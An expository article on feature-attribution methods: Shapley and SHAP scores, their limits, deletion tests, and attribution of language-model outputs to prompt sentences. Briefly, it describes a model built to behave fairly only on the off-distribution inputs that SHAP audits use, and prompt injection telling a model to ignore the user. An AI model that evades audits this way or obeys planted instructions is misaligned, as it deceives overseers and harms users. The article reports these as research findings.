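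Their first application was a logistic regression that predicted loan defaults. For each applicant, they ranked the features by score and changed up to ten of them to their average values, one after another. The predicted log odds of default fell much faster when they followed the marginal ranking. This result was certain in advance because the log odds in a logistic regression are a linear function of the features, so a feature's marginal score is exactly how much the log odds fall when that feature is changed to its average. The experiment illustrates what the marginal score means, but it doesn't show that a real applicant could change one feature without changing others.

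The second application used measurements of gene activity from leukaemia patients. Chen and colleagues picked 40 of 1,000 genes at random and simulated a drug response as the sum of their activity plus noise. They then fitted a lasso, which tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and ignore the rest. Ranking the genes by conditional scores recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by marginal scores, because conditional removal gives some credit to genes that the lasso ignored. Conditional scores are therefore useful for deciding which genes to test in a laboratory, although they also credit genes that merely correlate with a causal one.

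Replacing the lasso with an elastic net, a regression that shares weight among correlated features, was simpler and worked about as well. The elastic net's marginal scores also recovered more of the true genes than the lasso's did. Fitting it took seconds, whereas preparing the conditional scores took six hours on a 2018 laptop. So even for someone who wants to learn about the data, changing the model may be easier than changing the removal method.

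### Extrapolation and estimation error

Marginal removal makes the model extrapolate, and strong correlations make this much worse. If two features have the same spread and a correlation of 0.99, replacing one with a value from a randomly chosen person makes the typical difference between the two features ten times as large as in the real data.

The same problem affects the permutation test, which shuffles one column of the data. Hooker, Mentch and Zhou argue in *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) that a good measure of a feature's importance requires at least one more model. For a linear regression, they prove that shuffling feature j raises the sum of squared errors by an average of

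2 β_j² × Σ over people of (x_j − average of x_j)²,

where β_j is the feature's coefficient. Correlations with other features don't appear in this formula, since a linear model continues in a straight line beyond the data. A flexible model may do almost anything there. One alternative is to refit the model without the feature, as LOCO does. The remaining coefficients then absorb whatever part of the feature the others can predict, so the loss of accuracy reflects only the information that the feature alone provides. Refitting avoids strange inputs, but it no longer explains the existing model.

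In *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) call importance methods that shuffle features freely "flawed due to extrapolation errors". They propose replacements that reduce or eliminate these errors, such as knockoffs, which are artificial copies of the features that preserve their correlations.

Conditional removal keeps the model's inputs close to real data, but the analyst has to estimate what the removed features would look like given the kept ones. Twenty yes-or-no features have more than a million possible combinations, so most datasets contain few or no exact matches for a given person. In the hiring example, if the analyst estimated from a small sample that 80% of men had high lifting ability instead of 90%, gender's score would fall from 0.20 to 0.15 without any change in the model.

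Using only exact matches fails when features are continuous. Sundararajan and Najmi consider a person whose every value is unique in the dataset. Once one feature is kept, the only match is that person, so whichever feature comes first gets all the credit. Averaging over all orders then gives every feature the same score, whatever the model does. In the diabetes data, adding a tiny amount of noise is enough to cause this. Counting patients with similar values as matches helps, but the scores then depend on how similar the values must be, and Sundararajan and Najmi found no clear way to decide that.

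Frye and colleagues developed two methods for larger problems. One trains a generative model to produce realistic replacements, and the other trains a model to estimate v(S) directly. The second is more stable but less flexible. Both methods add a model that must also be checked, as Sarpong and Commey point out. An error in it would change the scores even if the model being explained worked perfectly.

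### Reporting the choice

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that report attribution scores, but they don't present it as an agreed standard. Three items concern removal: the baseline or source of replacement values, the value function, and any known weaknesses that apply to the case. Other items include the exact output being explained, the definition of a feature and the number of samples. For tabular data, Sarpong and Commey recommend reporting marginal TreeSHAP by default and discussing conditional scores when correlations between columns are meaningful, for example when one column is a function of another.

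In one worked example, a lender explains a tree model's predicted probability of default using 14 features. According to the report, the scores use marginal removal with 1,000 reference samples, and income and the ratio of debt to income have a correlation of 0.71. The report also includes the claim that marginal removal gives these two features too little credit for their joint effect. That claim is questionable, because marginal scores still add up to the full difference between the applicant's output and the average, and the credit is too little only when compared with the scores from another value function.

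For the hiring model, a useful entry would state that the scores come from marginal removal over all applicants. It would also state that when "man" was kept and lifting ability was randomised, half of the test inputs described men with low lifting ability, though only a tenth of the men in the data have low lifting ability.

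## Do the scores predict how the model responds when an input changes?

Even if a lender fully reports its removal method and computes every score exactly, a rejected applicant could still misread the scores. She would probably take each one as a prediction of how the model's output would change if she changed only that entry on her form. This is the narrowest causal claim one can make for a score, because it concerns only the model, but it can be false even for a model with two inputs.

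Take the model f = x₁(1 − 2x₂), the input (1, 1) and the fixed baseline (0, 0):

| Features kept | Input to the model | v(S) |
|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0) | 0 |
| x₁ | (1, 0) | 1 |
| x₂ | (0, 1) | 0 |
| Both | (1, 1) | −1 |

x₁ adds 1 if it comes first and −1 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 0. Yet setting x₁ to 0 moves the output from −1 to 0. x₂ adds 0 if it comes first and −2 if it comes second, so its score is −1, but setting x₂ to 0 raises the output by 2.

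The problem here comes from the averaging, since there is no sampling error and no correlation between features. With d features, each one comes last in one out of every d orders, and only those orders measure the effect of changing it while everything else keeps its actual value. With 20 features, that effect gets 5% of the weight. This matters when features interact, but not when the model just adds up a separate function of each feature, because each feature then contributes the same amount in every order.

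### Does a score of zero mean no effect?

Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, examine what a score of zero proves for each method. They start from a definition of irrelevance, which they call a null. A feature might be irrelevant because the model's function ignores it, because it adds no information once the other features are known, or because intervening on it wouldn't change the outcome. They then check separately whether an irrelevant feature must score zero and whether a feature that scores zero must be irrelevant.

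For Shapley values with causal removal, only the first claim holds, and it follows from the dummy condition. But a score of zero can also come from positive and negative contributions that cancel, as they do for x₁. The same reasoning applies to marginal removal. Conditional removal doesn't guarantee even the first claim, since it gave gender a score of 0.20 in a hiring model that ignores gender.

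Raskutti and colleagues know of no general condition that rules out cancellation, though they don't claim it is common. But people do falsely infer that an input has no effect when its score is zero or close to it. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) cites a study that used Shapley values to assess eligibility rules for cancer trials. The study concluded that rules with values close to zero had no effect on the hazard ratio, a measure of relative survival, but the values alone don't support this conclusion.

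### Misleading signs and sizes

Scores other than zero can mislead too. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a model with one feature, f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)², where x is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The average output is 0, and a person with x = 1 has an output of 2, so the feature's score is +2. Her output is already at its maximum, so any change to x would lower it, even though the positive score and her above-average x both seem to suggest that raising x further would increase it.

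Their other example is a model that multiplies independent features with averages of zero. The expected output is zero unless every feature is kept, so all the features get equal shares of the output, whatever their values. Suppose f = x₁x₂ and the input is (10, 0.1). The output is 1 and each feature scores 0.5. Raising x₁ by 1 raises the output to 1.1, while raising x₂ by 1 raises it to 11. The equal scores correctly reflect that replacing either feature with its average would reduce the output to zero, but they don't predict the effect of a small change.

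Kumar and colleagues connect this result with the additivity axiom. Without additivity, a rule could satisfy the other axioms while dividing the credit equally among all features that aren't dummies. Such a rule would suit a linear model poorly because it would ignore the size of the coefficients. The Shapley value divides the credit equally in the same way for the product model. Kumar and colleagues conclude that additivity makes the scores meaningful for additive models and much less so for others.

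They also cite interviews and a survey in which many data scientists misunderstood what SHAP scores represent, yet used them to decide whether a model was ready to deploy.

### Opposite behaviour, same score

Bilodeau and colleagues go beyond these examples and prove that, for a large class of methods and models, no way of reading the scores, however careful, can guarantee the right answer.

Suppose a model has one feature, with values spread evenly between −1 and 1, and we want to explain its output at x = 0. Within 0.2 of that point the model is f(x) = x, so raising x raises the output. Further to the left the output stays at −0.2, and further to the right it changes with slope β. The feature's SHAP score is

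f(0) − E(f(X)) = −0.16β.

A slope of 6.25 gives a score of −1, a slope of −6.25 gives +1, and a slope of 0 gives 0. If the model instead falls near 0, with f(x) = −x, and continues in the same way from its new end points, the score is still −0.16β. Someone who knows only the score therefore can't tell whether raising x slightly would raise or lower the output.

The theorem covers every method that is complete and linear. Completeness is the efficiency condition. Linearity requires that if a model is a sum of one-feature functions, each feature's score depends only on its own function. SHAP with marginal removal meets both conditions. So does integrated gradients, which adds up the model's gradients along a straight line from a baseline to the input. Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result for conditional removal but haven't proved one.

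The proof needs two assumptions. The replacement values must sometimes fall outside the range the reader is asking about, which a single training example can ensure. The family of possible models must also be flexible enough to vary freely outside that range, as moderately sized neural networks are. Then for any two kinds of behaviour near the input, such as flat and rising, there are two models, one of each kind, with the same score. Any rule based on the score must give the same verdict on both. In the worst case, its rate of correct detections therefore can't exceed its rate of false alarms, which is no better than random guessing.

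This result concerns what the scores can guarantee, and they may predict responses better for models produced by training. Bilodeau and colleagues address this possibility with a simple family of models, f(x) = axⁿ − x, where a is drawn from a standard normal distribution. For an input of 1 and a suitable baseline, they show that the score and the slope have opposite signs for between a quarter and half of these models.

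The proof and the opening example show different failures. The models in the proof have no interactions, so a feature's score correctly gives the average effect of replacing the feature with a baseline value, but it doesn't reveal the effect of a smaller change. In the opening example, an interaction makes the score wrong even for replacement with the baseline.

One response is to use the gradient, which Bilodeau and colleagues prove always identifies sensitivity to a small enough change. But that change may be too small to be useful. Raskutti and colleagues computed gradients for images of the digit 0. For the half that a classifier had recognised with great confidence, the gradients were almost zero everywhere, because the classifier's output had levelled off. Larger changes to the same pixels could still alter the output.

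Someone could also build a misleading model on purpose. Kumar and colleagues describe an attack by Slack and others in which a model discriminates illegally on realistic inputs but behaves differently on the off-distribution inputs that KernelSHAP creates, so the scores make the model look fair.

### Can an irrelevant feature outrank a relevant one?

Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, judge the scores against a logical definition of feature relevance. A set of features is sufficient if keeping their values fixed guarantees the model's output, whatever values the other features take. A sufficient set is minimal if no feature can be dropped without losing this guarantee. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, and irrelevant otherwise.

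Consider a classifier with four yes-or-no inputs. If x₁ = 1, it outputs 1 only when x₂ and x₄ are both 1. If x₁ = 0, it outputs 1 only when x₂ = 0 and x₃ = 1. For the input (1, 0, 1, 0) the output is 0, and the minimal sets are {x₁, x₂} and {x₁, x₄}. If all 16 inputs are equally likely, the Shapley values are:

| Feature | Value | Relevant? | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1 | Yes | −1/4 |
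| x₂ | 0 | Yes | 0 |
| x₃ | 1 | No | +1/12 |
| x₄ | 0 | Yes | −1/12 |

The irrelevant feature x₃ has a larger score than the relevant feature x₂. Changing x₁ alone, or x₂ and x₄ together, would change the output to 1, and neither requires changing x₃. Because the inputs are independent, marginal and conditional removal give the same scores, so neither can correct this ranking.

Huang and Marques-Silva found several such failures. Some irrelevant features had non-zero scores, some relevant features had scores of zero, and some predictions had both problems. Irrelevant features also sometimes ranked well above relevant ones. The researchers describe these failures as not at all uncommon. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant features can outrank relevant ones in Boolean functions with any number of variables. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023)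 suggests a cause. Any group of players can form in a cooperative game, but some sets of features should perhaps not count when explaining a prediction.

That paper's conclusion that Shapley values are "fundamentally flawed" for explanation seems too strong. The score of 1/12 for x₃ reflects the model's actual behavior, because x₃ would determine the output if x₁ were 0 and x₂ stayed at 0. This may matter to someone who wants to know how the classifier works in general, but it doesn't help explain why this particular output is 0 or how to change it. The proofs also concern logical functions, so they don't show how often the problem affects trained models that output probabilities.

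### Changing the value function, or asking the model directly

A different value function can make the scores meet this standard. Let v(S) = 1 if keeping the features in S guarantees the output, and 0 if it doesn't. Adding a feature can never make v fall, so contributions can't cancel. Every relevant feature turns at least one insufficient set into a sufficient one, so it scores above zero. Irrelevant features never do this, so they score zero. In the example, the scores become 2/3 for x₁, 1/6 each for x₂ and x₄, and 0 for x₃.

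Scores defined this way no longer show whether a feature raises or lowers the output, and a single input that never occurs in practice can make a set insufficient. They are also hard to compute. Huang and Marques-Silva argue that no version of the Shapley value that respects relevance is likely to have a fast algorithm, even for the logical circuits whose ordinary SHAP scores are quick to compute. They propose a simpler measure that requires a list of all the minimal sets, which they accept will be difficult to produce for complex models.

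To find out how the model would respond to one specific change, it is much easier to make the change and run the model than to predict the response from the scores. In the opening example, a single run at (0, 1) shows that setting x₁ to 0 raises the output to 0. Occlusion also changes the input and runs the model, so its zeros for the young person with a low income are correct answers to this question. They are unhelpful only for finding out which features the AND classifier uses.

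To check a range of possible changes, the analyst needs to know how steep the model can be. Suppose the model's output can't change faster than its input. The analyst wants to know whether raising a feature by up to 0.05 ever changes the output by 0.01. Any such change must be visible over a stretch at least 0.01 wide, so five evenly spaced queries will detect it. Without a limit on steepness, the queries could miss a narrow spike between them.

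The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features that can change together. Bilodeau and colleagues consider a watermark of ten pixels on an X-ray and ask whether changing the pixels by 5% can change the output by more than 1%. With the same limit on steepness, about 20,000 queries detect such sensitivity over 90% of the time and never give a false alarm. This is practical for a fast model, but few people would do it for every group of pixels. Kumar and colleagues allow that Shapley values might help guide an investigation without directly answering its questions. For example, an analyst could use them to choose which features to query first.

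### Tests with known answers

Raskutti and colleagues tested a range of global importance methods on ten synthetic datasets. Each dataset had 18 features, of which 12 were pure noise and six had a designed role. For methods that explain a model, they used the true function as the model, so that mistakes in training wouldn't affect the results. They then measured the share of total importance each method gave to irrelevant features under each definition of irrelevance. Only the definition changed, so the same scores could pass under one and fail under another.

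The table shows some of the results. SAGE is a Shapley method that measures a feature's contribution to predictive performance over a whole dataset. MinShap uses the same sets of features but takes the smallest contribution instead of the average.

| Features in question | Does the function respond to them? | Methods that credited them | Methods that gave them no credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy copies that the function ignores | No | Correlation | Lasso |
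| Early links in a causal chain, when the function uses only the last link | No | SAGE, correlation | MinShap |
| Near-copies that the function averages with the originals | Yes | Integrated gradients, permutation test | Lasso |

The near-copies in the last row add almost no information to the originals, so the lasso correctly leaves them out if the aim is a small set of useful predictors. But changing a near-copy changes the function's output, so integrated gradients and the permutation test are correct about how the model responds. SAGE did worst on the causal chains. The early links help to predict the outcome whenever the last link is missing, and SAGE averages over many sets in which it is missing.

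MinShap avoided that mistake but failed when features mattered only in combination. It scored every feature zero in the two datasets built from interactions, because it uses a feature's smallest contribution, and a feature that is useless without its partner contributes zero when the partner is absent. MinShap identifies features that add nothing to the full set only if a feature that adds nothing to one set also adds nothing to any larger set, a condition that interactions violate. Integrated gradients and the permutation test did well on these datasets.

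Bilodeau and colleagues tested local scores on five tabular and three image datasets. They trained ten networks on each dataset and computed scores for 20 test examples per network. They used the scores to judge whether raising a feature increases the output more than lowering it does, and whether the output is unusually sensitive to that feature. To find the correct answers, they varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range in either direction and recorded the outputs.

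SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost all of these experiments. Gradients, LIME and SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input) use only the model's behaviour near the input. These three did much better on some of the tabular data, but every method was close to random guessing on images.

The direction test put SHAP at an unnecessary disadvantage because it treated a high score as a sign that raising the feature would raise the output. In a linear model, SHAP's score is the coefficient times the feature's value minus its average, so a feature with a positive coefficient gets a negative score whenever its value is below average. SHAP would therefore do little better than guessing on this test even for a linear model, although dividing the score by that difference would always give the correct direction. This may explain why integrated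 gradients generally did worse with a baseline of zero, which was the average in the tabular data, than with each feature's minimum, since no value is below the minimum and the sign problem doesn't arise.

The experiment is still useful, because Bilodeau and colleagues point to published studies that interpret scores this way. But it is evidence against a common way of reading SHAP scores, whereas the theorem applies to every way. Both questions also concern small changes, which favors methods designed to measure their effects.

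### Deletion tests and retraining

For most real models and data, nobody has a list of correct scores, so analysts often use a deletion test instead. They remove features in order of their scores and record how quickly the output falls. An insertion test starts with an empty input and restores the features in the same order. A faster fall or recovery counts as evidence of a better ranking. The masking test for CXPlain was a deletion test, and so was the experiment in which Chen and colleagues set loan applicants' features to their averages.

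These tests also need a method for removing features, and they favour attribution methods that use the same one. The first step of a deletion test removes one feature and measures how far the output falls. If occlusion uses the same replacement value as the test, that drop equals the feature's occlusion score, so no other method's top-ranked feature can produce a larger drop.

The choice of removal method can even reverse the result. Suppose a model is f = 2x₁ + 3x₂ and ignores a third feature, x₃, which always equals x₂. Every feature averages zero, x₁ is independent of the others, and the input is (1, 1, 1), so the output is 5. Marginal removal gives scores of 2, 3 and 0, which puts x₂ first. Conditional removal gives 2, 1.5 and 1.5, which puts x₁ first. The table shows what happens when the analyst removes the top feature of each ranking:

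| First feature removed | Replaced by its average | Replaced by the best guess from the other features | Model retrained without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₂ (marginal ranking) | Output falls to 2 | Output stays at 5 | No loss of accuracy |
| x₁ (conditional ranking) | Output falls to 3 | Output falls to 3 | Loss of accuracy |

The marginal ranking does better when the test uses the average, and the conditional ranking does better with the best guess, so neither result shows which ranking is better in general. The test that uses the average is the relevant one for predicting what happens when someone changes only x₂.

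The last column of the table illustrates the idea behind ROAR (remove and retrain). Replacing pixels with grey squares may reduce a classifier's accuracy because the squares hide information, or only because the classifier has never seen such images. To separate these explanations, ROAR removes the top-ranked features from every training example, trains a new model on the altered data and measures its accuracy. The altered inputs are no longer unfamiliar, because the new model has trained on them.

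But retraining changes the question, as it does in LOCO, where x₂ looks unimportant because the new model can use x₃ instead. Retraining can also make an accurate ranking of pixels look poor. If a method always marks the outline of a digit, the blanked-out pixels still form the digit's shape, and a new model can learn to recognise the digit from that shape. ROAR is better for finding where the information in a dataset is than for predicting how an existing model will respond.

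Sarpong and Commey report that evaluations on the same benchmarks have produced incompatible conclusions about which attribution method is most faithful to the model. Differences in removal methods could explain some of the disagreement.

### What disagreement between methods means

Krishna and colleagues found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction, and they call this the disagreement problem. The impossibility theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues doesn't show that such disagreement is mathematically unavoidable, although Sarpong and Commey write that it does. On the models used in the theorem's proof, all complete and linear methods give the same score, and you can't tell from that score how the model behaves near the input. So agreement between methods is weak evidence that they are right, especially if they use the same removal method.

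Disagreement doesn't prove an error either. Raskutti and colleagues applied twelve methods to data on 300 molecular features of 461 tumours, to distinguish two types of cancer. The methods differed most in how widely they spread importance. Integrated gradients gave high importance to the protein beta-catenin because the predicted probability changed sharply with its level. Knockoffs, a method that compares each feature with an artificial copy, gave no sign that beta-catenin added information beyond the other features. The prediction hardly changed with the level of one microRNA, a type of small RNA molecule, but knockoffs and the lasso both gave it high importance.

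All of these results could be correct. Integrated gradients describes the trained model, while knockoffs and the lasso describe relationships in the data. Several other methods trained their own models, so the twelve sets of scores didn't all describe the same model. MinShap gave all 300 features a score of zero, probably because the features were so strongly correlated that none added much to the rest. A biologist choosing a molecule to alter in an experiment would get different suggestions from these methods. Raskutti and colleagues think any of these suggestions could justify a follow-up experiment, as long as the method behind it matches the biologist's question.

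Retraining the model can also change the scores, even when the method stays the same. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) claims a computer-checked proof that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete when the features are collinear, meaning that one nearly determines another. If lifting ability and gender were always equal, one training run might produce a hiring model that uses only lifting ability, and another might produce one that uses only gender. A ranking faithful to each model would put a different feature first each time, so it wouldn't be stable. A stable ranking would have to be wrong about one of the models or leave the two features unranked, which makes it incomplete. This is a serious problem for someone who wants to learn about the data from a ranking, but an auditor of the model the company uses can still change the gender field alone and see whether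 the decision changes.

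## How are a language model's outputs attributed to its inputs?

A language model takes in text, which has no separate field, such as gender, for an auditor to change. Software divides the text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model generates its response one token at a time. Before scoring anything, the analyst has to decide what counts as a feature, how to remove one, and how to turn the response into a number.

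### Features, removal and output

A feature can be a token, a word, a sentence or a whole document. Using larger features takes fewer runs of the model, but the scores don't show which part of a feature mattered. Many systems search for documents and add them to the prompt before the model answers, and their users often want to know which document or sentence an answer came from.

The simplest way to remove a sentence is to delete it, as Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues do in *ContextCite* (2024). In *SPEX*, Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025) replace each removed word with a mask symbol. The tests in *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) leave the text unchanged but block the model's attention to the chosen tokens, so they can't affect how it processes the others.

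Removing a token can easily make an input off-distribution, meaning unlike anything the model saw in training. Deleting a verb may do this, while deleting "not" leaves a fluent sentence with the opposite meaning. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) uses a softer removal that randomly erases part of a token's internal vector. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the results of deletion tests on prompts also depend on whether the analyst masks or replaces tokens.

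The output is usually the log-probability of the response the model originally gave. The analyst removes part of the prompt and recomputes the probability of that same response. For example, if the tokens of a three-token answer have probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the answer's probability is their product, 0.36. If deleting a sentence from the prompt lowers the last token's probability to 0.05, the product falls to 0.036 and the log-probability falls by ln 10, or about 2.3.

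To explain one statement in a long response, the analyst keeps everything the model wrote before it and measures only the statement's own tokens. This can hide a source, because a model that has already stated a fact in its first paragraph may repeat it in the third even after the analyst deletes the input sentence the fact came from.

Computing exact Shapley values is infeasible for most prompts, since even 20 sentences would require 1,048,576 runs of the model. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) scores whole documents instead of sentences, but still finds exact values feasible only for a small number of documents. It also warns against assuming that the documents are independent, since those retrieved for the same question tend to overlap.

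### ContextCite

ContextCite gets by with far fewer runs by assuming that only a few sources matter:

1. Split the context into sources, usually sentences.
2. Keep each source with probability 1/2 and delete the rest.
3. Run the model on what remains and record the probability p of the original response.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 between 32 and 256 times.
5. Fit a linear model that predicts the log odds of the response from which sources were present. Its weights are the scores.

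The fit uses a lasso, which sets most of the weights to zero. To check that this is reasonable, Cohen-Wang and colleagues counted the sources whose deletion changed the probability of a statement by at least a factor of two. They found few, even in long contexts. In one example, about the weather in Antarctica, 32 runs were enough to fit the weights for a context of 98 sentences. Two of the sentences accounted for most of the variation, and the effect of deleting both was close to the sum of their separate effects.

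LIME and KernelSHAP also fit linear models, but ContextCite gives every subset the same weight. With no lasso penalty and all subsets included, its scores would be the Banzhaf values of the log odds, which don't have to add up to the total change.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested the scores in two ways. They deleted the one, three or five highest-scoring sources and measured how far the log-probability fell. They also deleted random sets of sources, predicted each result by adding up the scores of the remaining sources, and computed the rank correlation between the predictions and the actual probabilities. They ran these tests on Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, using up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets, two of questions and one of news articles to summarise.

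With only 32 runs, ContextCite matched or beat the alternatives, which included removing one source at a time and adding up the model's attention weights. Attention weights did nearly as well on Llama but poorly on Phi. Both tests delete sentences, as ContextCite does, and tests usually favor methods that remove inputs the same way. The tests are still good for a user who wants to know what would happen if those sentences were missing.

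Another experiment tested ContextCite on prompt injection attacks, where the correct answer was known. In such an attack, someone hides an instruction in a document, such as an order to ignore the user's question. ContextCite ranked the planted text as the most influential source in more than 95% of cases.

The weights are harder to determine for longer inputs. *Tokengeist* (2026) applies the method to conversations with AI agents, using 64 runs for conversations with a median of 77 sentences. When there are fewer runs than sentences, many sets of weights fit the data equally well, and the lasso selects one with few non-zero scores. *Tokengeist* also traces a response back through earlier turns, attributing it to a previous message and then attributing that message to its own sources. Each step takes another 64 runs, compared with a single run for scores based on attention.

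### Finding combinations with SPEX

A single score per sentence can't show how sentences work together. Suppose the output is 1 when the model gives its answer and 0 when it doesn't. If two sentences state the same fact, either is enough, so the output is x₁ OR x₂. If the model has to combine two facts, the output is x₁ AND x₂. A linear fit over all four subsets and the Shapley value both give each sentence a weight of 1/2 in either case.

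SPEX measures interactions with a Fourier transform. Let f(S) be the output when only the features in S are present. For each set of features T, the transform has a coefficient

F(T) = (1/2ⁿ) × Σ over S of (−1)^|S ∩ T| × f(S),

where n is the number of features. For the pair of sentences, this is (0 − 1 − 1 + 1)/4 = −1/4 in the OR case and (0 − 0 − 0 + 1)/4 = +1/4 in the AND case, so its sign separates redundant sentences from complementary ones.

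One hundred features have about 10³⁰ coefficients. SPEX works only because most are close to zero, and it chooses its masks to exploit this. Each group of 256 masks sorts the coefficients into 256 bins and gives the total for each bin. If few coefficients are large, most bins contain at most one large coefficient. SPEX then flips the same features in every mask of the group, removing those that were present and restoring those that were absent. A coefficient changes sign if its set contains an odd number of the flipped features. Repeating this with different features produces a pattern of sign changes that identifies the set. SPEX uses an error-correcting code to choose which features to flip, so it can still identify the set when smaller coefficients add noise.

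For 100 features and interactions among up to five of them, this takes about 20,000 runs. Kang and colleagues measured R², the share of variation in the model's output that the explanation predicts, on 10,000 new random masks. On long inputs, SPEX improved on methods with one score per feature by up to 20%. In a question-answering dataset where people had marked the sentences needed for each answer, SPEX recovered more of the marked sentences than other interaction methods did. In one context of 128 sentences, its strongest three-way interaction consisted of exactly the three marked sentences.

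SHAP does badly on this measure. Suppose three sentences each state the answer, and any one of them is enough to raise the output from 0 to 1. Each sentence has a Shapley value of 1/3, so SHAP predicts an output of 1/3 when only one is present, but the actual output is 1. Over all eight subsets of the sentences, SHAP's R² is −0.90, worse than always guessing the average output. The best linear fit has an R² of 0.43. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) note in *ProxySPEX* that SHAP also had a negative R² in the SPEX experiments, and they use a lasso as their baseline instead.

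Kang and colleagues also looked at a mistake by GPT-4o mini. They changed the trolley problem, a well-known moral puzzle, so that the trolley was heading away from the people on the track. There was then no reason to pull the lever, but the model rejected the statement "You should not pull the lever" 92.1% of the time. SHAP gave the most negative scores to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found a negative interaction among four words: the two occurrences of "trolley", "pulling" and "lever". Kang and colleagues suggest that the model had overfitted to the original puzzle, which is plausible, but the interaction only shows that these words jointly pushed the model towards the wrong answer.

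### Fewer runs with ProxySPEX

ProxySPEX needs about a tenth as many runs as SPEX, or roughly 2,000 for 100 features. Butler and colleagues found in two tasks that when a group of features has a large interaction, smaller groups within it usually do too. ProxySPEX relies on this pattern, which decision trees learn easily because they add one feature at a time.

ProxySPEX runs the model on randomly masked inputs, trains boosted decision trees to predict the outputs, and calculates the trees' Fourier coefficients exactly. About 200 coefficients retain nearly all of the trees' accuracy. Butler and colleagues tested the method on film reviews, two question-answering datasets and captioned images, using models that included Llama-3.1-8B. Its explanations predicted the outputs about 15% to 25% better than the lasso's, and removing the features it selected changed the output over 20% more. With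 the same number of runs, SPEX was often no better than the lasso.

The trees do poorly when features matter only in combination. Kang and colleagues illustrate an interaction with the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress". In an idealised version, removing either "never" or "fails" makes the review negative, but removing both leaves it positive. The pair then has a large coefficient and each word alone has a coefficient of zero, so a tree has no single-word effect to start from.

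Both methods also depend on strong interactions being rare, which researchers have since checked on newer models. *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (2026) sampled 20 prompts for each combination of model and dataset, and found few strong interactions in models such as Qwen3-8B, Gemma-3-12B and Phi-4. In *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026), the strongest 3% to 5% of interactions were enough to reproduce a model's outputs on all masked versions of a prompt. The interactions in *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* are ANDs and ORs rather than Fourier coefficients, but an AND of three features has only eight non-zero Fourier coefficients, so having only a few such interactions also makes the Fourier transform sparse.

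### Models that hide their probabilities

These methods need the probability of a given response, which many companies don't provide. Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, had to leave out the Claude and GPT-5 families for this reason. One workaround is to use an open model in place of the closed one. *RoPE-LIME* (2026) takes text from a closed model and uses a smaller open model to compute the scores. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) trains a stand-in with 181 million parameters on prompts and responses.

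Chlenski and colleagues tested whether one model's scores predict another's. They deleted one sentence at a time from 3,270 yes-or-no questions with accompanying passages, and compared eleven models, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Llama 4 Maverick. For the typical pair, one model's log odds accounted for 72% of the variation in the other's, but its deletion effects accounted for only 45%. When one model was open and the other closed, deletion effects accounted for 40%.

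Some of this gap arises because models often agree on the correct answer, which raises the first figure. When both models answered correctly, the deletion effects agreed more closely than the log odds did. Still, 40% is too low to rely on for a single prompt. Attention weights are not a substitute, because they accounted for less than 1% of the variation in deletion effects, even though they were very similar across the open models.

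### A source can matter without being right

Cohen-Wang and colleagues distinguish sources that cause a model to generate a statement from sources that support the statement. If a model misreads the sentence "The bridge did not close in 2019" and answers that the bridge did close that year, ContextCite should give that sentence a high score. The score correctly identifies where the error came from, but a user who took it as a citation would think the source confirmed the answer. Even a source that does support the answer may be false.

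Checking whether the sources support an answer is a separate step from scoring them. Cohen-Wang and colleagues gave Llama-3-8B the highest-scoring sources for each of its own answers and asked it whether the answer followed from them. Its responses distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones better than when it was given the whole context.

A sentence can also support an answer and still score near zero if the model learned the same fact in training, as Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) point out in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*. They tested ContextCite and three other methods on Llama-3-8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B before and after further training. For Llama-3-8B, agreement between the rankings before and after was only 0.36 to 0.43, where 1 means identical. They also built a set of 1,987 cybersecurity questions, each with three passages from the training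 documents and three from documents the model had never seen. None of the methods reliably distinguished the two kinds of passage.

If deleting the sentence leaves the response unchanged, a score of zero correctly measures the effect of deleting it, although Trinh and colleagues count these low scores as unfaithful. This is the OR problem again, but here one of the inputs is the model's training, which the analyst can't remove by editing the prompt. So a low score doesn't show that a source is irrelevant to the answer, though a high score is good evidence that the model used it.

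### SHAP scores for a model's internal features

Researchers can also treat a model's internal activity as the input. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites this activity as a long list of features, most of which are zero for any given text. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (Xie and Al-Moubayed, 2026) applies one with 32,768 features to layer 7 of GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019.

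Xie and Al-Moubayed trained two probes, small classifiers that predict from these features whether a sentence from a film review is positive. One was linear and the other was a small neural network, and both were about 75% accurate. They then used SHAP to score how much each feature contributed to the probe's prediction. To test the scores, they changed the features inside GPT-2, either setting one to zero (ablation) or increasing it (steering), and measured how this changed the likelihood of "wonderful" relative to "awful" as the next word.

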